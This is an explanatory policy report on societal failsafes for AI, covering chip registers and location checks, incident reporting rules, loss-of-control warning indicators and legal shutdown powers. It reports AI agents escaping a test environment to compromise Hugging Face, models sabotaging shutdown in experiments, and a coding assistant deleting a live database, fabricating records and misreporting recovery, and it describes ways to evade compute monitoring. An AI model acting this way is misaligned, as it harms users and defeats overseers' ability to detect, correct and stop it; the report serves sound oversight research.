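# Societal failsafes for AI: what counts as one and which candidates exist today

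## What is a societal failsafe for AI?

A societal failsafe for artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement outside an AI company that limits harm after the company's own safeguards have failed. Examples would be a public authority that can order a dangerous system offline, or a hospital's ability to keep treating patients when the AI software it relies on has to stop. Engineers in older industries have long assumed that any single protection will eventually fail, so they add a backup. For AI, most of these arrangements are only proposals. Legislators tend to picture them as a switch, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez argues that this picture is misleading because having a switch doesn't settle who may use it or on what evidence.

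### Brakes and generators

Engineers use "fail-safe" in a narrow sense, for a system that moves to a safe state when part of it fails. The usual example is the air brake on a train. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and the pressure in it holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or two cars separate, the pressure drops, and a valve on each car lets stored air push the brake shoes against the wheels, even if nobody has noticed the fault. Many chemical plants follow the same principle. Perez explains that in a common configuration, a loss of power or signal drives the process towards a safe state. Railways once applied the principle to people too. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who ran over a warning detonator, a small explosive charge on the rail, and then met no further signal had to assume there was danger.

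A hospital's backup generator, unlike the brake, needs a working trigger. It sits idle until the mains supply fails. Then a sensor has to register the loss, a controller has to start the engine, and a switch has to move the wards' circuits across. If the starter battery is flat, the hospital stays dark. A trigger can also work and achieve nothing. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded during a release of toxic gas, but the operators blamed the high pressure on a long-standing problem with condensate, and four workers died.

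A fail-safe device, such as a train's air brakes, protects against a particular fault and for a particular length of time. In July 2013 an engineer left a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Its hand brakes and air brakes together held it in place. That night a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply air, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

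Nearly every candidate for a societal failsafe for AI depends on somebody noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting. The word "failsafe" is therefore looser here than in engineering, and it should not suggest that safety is automatic. Some designs that exist only on paper come closer to the engineering sense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation from autonomous systems. If that authorisation lapsed unless people kept renewing it, the system would stop when they did nothing.

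### What the term covers and what it leaves out

The definition excludes a developer's own safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones), sandboxes that keep a system off the open internet, and the company's ability to withdraw its product. Carrying out an outside order may still require those controls, which makes the order less independent of the developer than it looks.

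A failsafe presumes that a dangerous system has already reached the world, whereas licensing and testing before release try to prevent that. The same tool can serve both purposes. For example, officials who track large concentrations of chips might use the records to catch an unlicensed project or to find a system that has escaped its constraints.

Only some resilience measures are failsafes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it while vital services continue, recovering from it, and adapting so that the next one does less damage. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA to resist a biological attack, keeping offline backups to recover from a cyberattack, and using insurance to adapt. Under "absorb", it lists dividing a network into segments and shutting down infected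 machines while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going. This is a failsafe because an event triggers it and it limits the damage while the event lasts. Media literacy, another of the report's examples, makes a population more resilient but isn't a failsafe, because no event triggers it.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently, into a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. Failsafes belong mostly with coping. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they could not easily tell whether the country's level of preparation was adequate, because they had no defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries. Adequacy is easier to judge for a single arrangement with one job than for a whole country.

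### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file. Inference means running the trained model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Training and inference both use compute, which is computing power measured in operations or in chips and time. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools with little human involvement, for instance by running code or using a customer's accounts.

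The weights matter most for a failsafe because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, even if its developer objects. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and after that no one can recall every copy.

Loss of control has competing definitions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, applies the term to situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition is more useful for designing a backstop because it includes incidents where the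 system is still fairly easy to stop.

### Six tests

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a simple off switch works only if people find the danger in time, locate the system, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. A switch could meet those conditions on paper and still fail in an emergency. Six tests cover more of the requirements, and the hospital generator shows what passing them involves.

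A backstop needs *independence* from the system that failed. A hospital's backup generator has its own fuel and controls, and a careful hospital keeps it out of any basement that could flood in the same storm that cuts the power. Independence is harder to achieve when the system is software that can plan. A capable agent might work around a shutdown or corrupt the evidence people would need before ordering one, and Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A regulator that used a model to oversee that same model would not meet this requirement.

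A societal failsafe also needs *a clear trigger and a clear decider*. The hospital generator's trigger is a voltage below a set level for a set time, and its decider is a control box, so no person has to approve the start. For AI, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Perez looked at smaller harms, using two language models from rival laboratories to code about 1,400 incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that passed screening, nothing stopped the system. That percentage is rough because the incidents come from a database of news reports. In cases of deepfakes and fraud, somebody often had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to use them, while in cases involving vehicles and robots the means themselves were mostly missing.

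A failsafe lacks *reach* when its operators don't have the means to act on everything it is supposed to cover. A generator supplies only the circuits wired to it, so a ventilator plugged into the wrong socket loses power even if the engine runs well. An AI agent may depend on one company's model, another's data centre and a customer's passwords, and stopping it at any one of these can leave activity going elsewhere. An order to the developer of an open-weight model doesn't affect the copies that other people hold.

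The *speed* a failsafe needs depends on how quickly the harm develops. American hospitals generally expect emergency power within about ten seconds, and batteries run the equipment that cannot wait that long. For AI, the time available might be shorter or far longer. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A country's slide into dependence on AI could take years, so no single arrangement will suit both cases.

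The *side effects must be survivable and reversible*. A generator must not feed current back into the street's power lines, where it could kill a repair crew, and it must return the load to the mains when they come back on. Plans for extreme AI emergencies could do far more harm. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, authorities shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage, which could include the deaths of people on life support. Officials who expect such damage will hesitate, and Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to act if societies have prepared for the consequences. This test therefore also affects whether anyone uses the failsafe.

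The last criterion is *proof by testing*. Hospitals regularly run their generators under load, because running them without load shows only that they start. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts at AI resilience as uneven and largely untested. Strength on one criterion does not make up for failure on another, just as a generator that starts in two seconds is useless if it has no fuel.

### Why look outside the developer

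One case for outside backstops comes from people who have inspected a developer's safeguards and found the risk low. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. A model is misaligned if it uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Anthropic judged that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, however, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would mitigate catastrophic harm.

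The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

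Even so, safety that comes from limited capability shrinks as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve fast enough to replace it. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the remaining margin may be small. The reviewers, who drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

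Safeguards can also fail without any scheming by an AI. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. OpenAI had a more dramatic failure in July 2026, when agents broke out of a test environment and some seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face's defences fit the definition of a societal failsafe, but they protected only its own servers.

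Outside review does not fill the gap, because reviewers mostly need an invitation from the AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part.

### How much can a backstop do?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat backstops as an ordinary part of living with a powerful technology. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades as organisations learn to use it. Because nobody can reliably identify the risks of such a technology before people deploy it, they argue, policy should concentrate on limiting damage. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few licence holders because this creates single points of failure, with few other protections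 if weights leak or an alignment technique fails. One precedent they cite is the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets collapsed suddenly, probably in part because of automated trading. It led to new circuit breakers on trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor want control at the lowest workable level, so their view favours defences at individual banks, hospitals and software firms over a national control room. They also support open model releases, while conceding that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. An open release gives defenders better tools, but the developer can no longer recall the model. The Hugging Face episode partly supports their view, because a local defender stopped the attack. But it also shows that a system can cause trouble from inside a laboratory, before slow adoption can limit its effects.

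A more qualified position is that backstops work up to a certain level of danger. Gruetzemacher comes closest to this view, distinguishing cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Response plans make sense only for the costly cases, since no response will help in the impossible ones. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too quickly for human oversight, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. For a system that deliberately resists, the plan is a series of escalating steps. Preparation might also move a scenario from the impossible category to the costly one, because even a superintelligence cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits. One application is a power station that people can shut down by hand. The framework is untried, and it leaves out detection and verification, which are needed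 to trigger a response.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that backstops would fail against an AI system far more capable than its makers. It would outplay them as a strong chess program outplays a person, with moves they could not foresee. It would have every reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and humanity would get no second attempt. On this reasoning, a successful drill is little evidence that a backstop would work, because the system in the drill is less capable than the one the backstop is meant to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider an international halt to building such systems the only adequate measure.

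Experiments lend this limited support. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Perez summarises, ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that a user's instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the present frontier. The paper also separates the finding that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim, which needs further argument, that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

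Another reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is practical. Perez points out that a model produces only output, which does something only when ordinary software carries it out. People can stop that software by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This reply holds while people control the machines. It does not cover a copy of the weights on chips that nobody has located, and it assumes that somebody knows there is a reason to stop the software. Perez grants that a more capable system might take only actions that nobody would catch, in which case a year with no detected problems would not be evidence of safety.

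Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a dangerous system would show warning signs while people could still stop it. A halt on development would still need outside enforcement, because somebody would have to find the forbidden training run and have the authority to shut it down.

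## How would anyone outside an AI company notice an emergency?

Before anyone can stop a dangerous AI system or a forbidden training run, somebody has to know about it. Monitoring provides that knowledge but doesn't stop the system or the run by itself. At present, AI companies hold most of this knowledge. For example, OpenAI identified the source of the Hugging Face break-in.

Most proposals for outside monitoring start with chips, because the most capable models need a great many of them and few companies make them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts possible checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it, or what it is doing. These categories come from US export controls, which keep advanced chips out of China and some other countries, and most existing chip monitoring is meant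 to enforce them. An emergency is harder to detect, because a chip can be in the right country, with an approved owner, and still be running a system that nobody controls.

### Where the chips are

A chip register would list who holds large numbers of chips and at which sites. Sellers or data-centre operators would submit the entries, which would show a regulator where large-scale training is physically possible. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general register, but both collect some of the information one would contain. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales there to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce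 Department therefore gets a partial list of chips abroad but no list of chips in the United States. In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use to a European database, which shows large sites but doesn't count chips.

Location checks would show whether a chip is still in the place listed in its paperwork. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular version. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which includes a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip listed as being in Malaysia were actually in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore,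 its reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine in Malaysia answer instead.

Developers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may disagree. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, Congressman Bill Foster says company representatives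 told him they could do it. Nvidia did not put this in writing.

Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require some such check for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was still a bill, but its prospects were good. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The resulting sensor could be weak. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a mechanism and lets it choose periodic on-site audits over signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date of an audit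 can rearrange the evidence.

An Nvidia programme comes closest to a working pilot. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as one very large training cluster might hold. The government sees the readings at audit, after the customer does.

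Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests metering, in which chips would record enough about their use to show a violation without revealing sensitive data. A meter could in principle show that ten thousand chips had run at full capacity for a month, even if their owner had told nobody. Metering remains a proposal, as does Foster's plan for a law that would go beyond monitoring by preventing an advanced chip from connecting without a valid operating licence.

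### Who is renting them, and what for

Many AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to notice unusual customers. Banks have to verify their clients' identities, and the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for US cloud providers in January 2024. Providers would have had to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended.

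The November 2026 rule partly overlaps with this and is law. A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to any company that is headquartered, or has a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close a gap that let companies rent restricted chips in a third country when they could not buy them. Operators therefore have to find out who owns their large customers. But a US company renting from a US provider needs no such licence, whatever it runs.

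Reports of large training runs would reveal more about how computing power is used. The United States briefly required them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, to make developers tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly, but the rule was unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The 2026 chip rule concerns exports and foreign customers and does not restore the reporting requirement.

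The EU has the strongest reporting rule in force. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 to decide which developers it covers. It doesn't require them to report a training run, but the largest must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. In China, companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration when they publicly launch generative AI with influence over public opinion, so a model used only inside a laboratory can go unreported.

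### Why a training run is easier to find than a running copy

An illustrative calculation shows what outsiders could learn by counting chips. A training run might need 10^26 operations, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a developer might get from an H100. Ten thousand of these chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so the smaller cluster needs about 13 megawatts and the larger about 130, before cooling. The electricity company, the builders and the chip seller all know that such a site exists.

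Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen chips can hold the weights. Two standard servers, with sixteen chips between them, leave some working memory and draw about 20 kilowatts. Sixteen chips are 1/625 of the smaller training cluster, and an ordinary business could rent them without attracting attention.

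Outsiders could therefore detect the making of a new frontier model weeks or months ahead, but the same instruments would almost certainly miss one escaped copy. They would be somewhat better at detecting a system that makes many copies of itself. A thousand copies at sixteen chips each would need 16,000 chips, and someone would be paying for them or would notice that their own chips were in use. Even then, the surge in inference would be ambiguous, because a popular product also causes one.

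Lowering the threshold has limited benefit because a regulator then has to watch more ordinary data centres. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, takes 29 days on 10,000 of these chips or 289 days on 1,000.

### Reports after something goes wrong

Outsiders are more likely to notice an escaped copy of an AI from what it does. Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and these requirements are the most developed legal means of detecting an emergency.

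In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice that most large developers use to show compliance, a first report is due within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents there. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until January 2027. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, with a one-hour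 limit for critical infrastructure, though the duty isn't specific to AI. A 2025 US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists loss of control as something the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

All the AI-specific reporting duties depend on the company whose safeguards have just failed. The deadline usually starts when the company learns of the incident, so an incident it doesn't detect can go unreported. The definitions also leave gaps. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would have to qualify under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

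### Warning signs of loss of control

Reports would be more useful if people agreed beforehand on what to look for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that US intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts first list indicators, the behaviours that would signal trouble. They then collect indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The report proposes seven indicators for AI. The right-hand column below is an inference from who normally holds the relevant records.

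| Indicator | What it might look like | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning; invented justifications | The developer, and evaluators with access to those records |
| Manipulation | Behaviour that shifts with how susceptible a person is | Users and the organisations that deploy the system |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user | Researchers who can compare many conversations |
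| Self-preservation | Concealed errors; resistance to shutdown or correction | Whoever operates the system |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Odd calls to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions | Cloud providers, and security staff at customers and victims |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Success in training, then harmful results in unfamiliar settings | Organisations that deploy the system |
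| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes to the model; slowly declining truthfulness | The developer, and to some extent long-term users |

Of these, outsiders have the best chance of noticing resource acquisition, because security teams already search for stolen passwords and strange network traffic. Scheming is probably the most worrying and the hardest to observe from outside, because the evidence is mainly in the developer's records.

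Tkeshelashvili and colleagues document a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. A customer with access to the database could discover all of this without knowing anything about the model's internals.

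Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels. At level 0, AI systems show no indications. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several deployments, or two indicators appearing together. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer contain the system. The scale needs calibration, because two analysts could reasonably assign the same event to different levels. The database episode involved concealment and measurable harm, and the report links it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, so it fits much of the description of level 4. But the report also calls the episode isolated and quickly contained, which sounds more like level 2.

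The report takes no position on today's level. It warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and may act too fast for people to contain them after an alarm. Members of its working group, which included frontier AI companies, therefore want continuous monitoring after release. That would produce better data, but most of it would again go to the developer unless a law or contract required otherwise.

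### Ways around the sensors

More efficient training weakens any fixed threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many two years from now, and 10,000 of the chips in the example could train it in 36 days. Regulators can lower the threshold, and the Commission can amend the EU's. This keeps the newest models in view, since their developers tend to use efficiency gains for even larger training runs. It works less well once a dangerous ability takes little compute to reproduce, because a threshold low enough to cover models that copy the ability would also cover many harmless projects.

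Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each add up to the 100,000 in the example, and none would look exceptional alone. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres. The legal thresholds in Europe and California count operations per model, wherever they take place, so a developer that splits the work still has the same duties. To catch one that ignores them, a regulator would need records that link sites by owner or customer. Heavy traffic between sites might also reveal a split run, although new training methods keep reducing how much data the sites must exchange.

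Most chip-based monitoring does not work for open-weight models. Someone who downloads the weights has no large training run to report and may need only sixteen chips to run the model. Cloud checks catch some of these users, but not those who own their hardware. When those users cause harm, the only people left to notice are the victims, so California's public reporting channel is more relevant here than the duties the state places on developers.

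Chip tracking also raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade association ITI argues that compulsory tracking would suggest growing US government control over American AI products and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that US regulators could gain access to the location and operating status of chips even at research institutions in Europe or Asia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a location signal shows only a chip's approximate region, not which models the chip is training or what data it processes. It adds that chip operators already collect far more, including each chip's temperature and power use.

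That answers the complaint about location, but a check that reveals nothing about the work on a chip would contribute little in an emergency, because it can't show that the work is dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues instead for closer vetting of customers and more monitoring of cloud infrastructure, on the grounds that chips are modular and mobile by design. Officials would learn more about how chips are used, but the greater intrusion on customers' business would sharpen the privacy dispute. Power readings might be a workable compromise, since they can help distinguish a long training run from idle machines without exposing the model, though they would still show a competitor when a run began and how big it was.

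Smuggled chips would leave a serious gap in any register. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that tens of thousands of chips evade US export controls each year. Ten thousand would be enough for the illustrative 289-day run if smugglers could bring them together. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A register that covered only chips sold by US companies would miss a supply like that.

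Supporters of location checks can reply that a smuggled chip would at least stop responding. If every exported chip had to respond regularly, a missed response would give inspectors an address to visit. But chips also stop responding when they break or sit in a warehouse, and those sold without the feature would never have responded. The checks would probably make smuggling more expensive and show roughly how much of it there is, but they would rarely show where the chips had gone.

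### Testing with an undeclared run

Officials could test these sensors by trying to evade them. A government laboratory might rent 10,000 chips through newly created companies and start a harmless training run without declaring it, with only a few people aware of the test. The organisers would record which sensors detected the run, how many hours passed before a responsible official heard about it, and whether the alert identified the right site. They could then repeat the test with the work split among three providers, and add large, legitimate jobs, such as weather simulations, to count false alarms.

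Three days on 10,000 chips is 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost a modest $2.2 million or so at an assumed $3 an hour. The run would use only about 10^24 operations, one per cent of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, so nobody would break a reporting rule by not disclosing it. Organisers would have to set a lower threshold for the exercise or judge the sensors by whether they detected the pace of the work.

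Other sensors need different tests. Inspectors could move a few registered chips to another country and unplug others to see whether the location system detects either change. A harmless program on sixteen rented chips could request permissions it shouldn't have and open unexpected connections, to test whether the provider's security staff react. Sending a mock incident report on a Saturday night would show whether anyone reads the inbox then.

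Identity checks have a precedent outside AI. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office set up a company that existed only on paper, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave it a genuine licence for radioactive materials. The investigators altered the licence, and two suppliers agreed to sell them equipment containing such material. They also applied for a licence in Maryland, but withdrew when state officials said they would have to inspect the company's premises.

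## Who can legally order an AI system shut down?

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In the United States, no federal law expressly lets an official order a developer to shut down a model because it is dangerous. Officials would have to adapt powers that Congress wrote for exports, sanctions, factories and telephone lines. The main proposal in Congress would create an express power, but officials could use it only after an event listed in the bill had already happened. The European Union has had a power that applies directly to AI models since August 2026, and British ministers could create one during an emergency.

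### American powers in force

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it binds | Does it reach a model running in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A judgement that foreign access threatens national security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | Anyone who exports the item or releases it to a foreign national | Only through foreign users and staff |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | President | Property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Rarely, if the developer is American |
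| Defense Production Act | A finding that an order would promote national defence | President, or a department acting for the president | Companies' materials, services and facilities | Yes, but its purpose is to make companies supply things |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | President | Communications facilities | Possibly, by closing the network around it |
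| Court injunction | A lawsuit that shows likely irreparable harm | Judge | The defendant and anyone acting with it | Yes |

An administration in a hurry would probably turn to export controls. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without declaring an emergency, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. The rules can apply within the country because giving a foreign national in California access to controlled technology can count as an export. A June 2026 letter relied on this. According to *The Captured Exception*, in the newsletter harmoniousdiscourse, the letter required a licence before any foreign national, even one of Anthropic's own engineers, could use two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it saw no other way to comply. But the letter was about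 foreigners' access, so a developer that could sort its users by nationality could obey a similar letter and keep its model running. An uncontrolled agent on an American server with no foreign user might not breach such a letter.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which underlies most US sanctions, applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. It would be a poor fit for a Californian company whose own model had gone wrong, but a better one for a foreign chatbot. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used authority based on the act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and gave existing customers about three months before their updates stopped. The act exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions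 on the video app TikTok, and an AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too.

The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for President Biden's reporting rule, lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence. In principle, an official could allocate a data centre's chips to other work, which would stop whatever they were running. A court might well see that as a pretext for a shutdown order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute gave him that power. Most of the Defense Production Act also lapses unless Congress renews it periodically.

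Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or take control of them. Wired networks carry nearly all of a data centre's traffic, so the law's stricter condition, war or the threat of war, would usually apply. It's uncertain whether a data centre itself counts as a "facility or station for wire communication", since Congress had telephone exchanges and telegraph offices in mind. If it doesn't, section 706 would let the president disconnect the building from its networks but not stop the computers inside it.

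The clearest legal authority is a court injunction. A federal judge can order a company to stop breaking the law, and in an urgent case can issue a temporary restraining order for up to 14 days before hearing the other side. But the judge can act only after someone with a legal claim sues and produces evidence of immediate, irreparable harm, and for many AI dangers the developer holds that evidence.

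Warrants are more promising against an escaped copy of a model, because a judge can authorise action on machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed hackers' remote-access scripts from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. A similar warrant might let agents delete an escaped model's files if they knew which computers held them.

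### Europe, Britain and China

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the most direct power in force, lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can order a measure if it is "necessary and appropriate", without waiting for an incident. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

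The procedure could be slow. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides, though it can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. The power also applies only to the European market, so a company could comply by cutting off its European customers while still running the same model for everyone else. The Act generally doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

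Britain has no power written specifically for AI, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make almost any rule in an emergency that Parliament could make. The King, on ministers' advice, can issue emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. A senior minister can issue them if there is no time to involve the King. Human welfare includes communications, health services, and supplies of money, food and energy, so a serious AI incident could qualify, even if it began abroad. The regulations can also be issued when an emergency is "about to occur".

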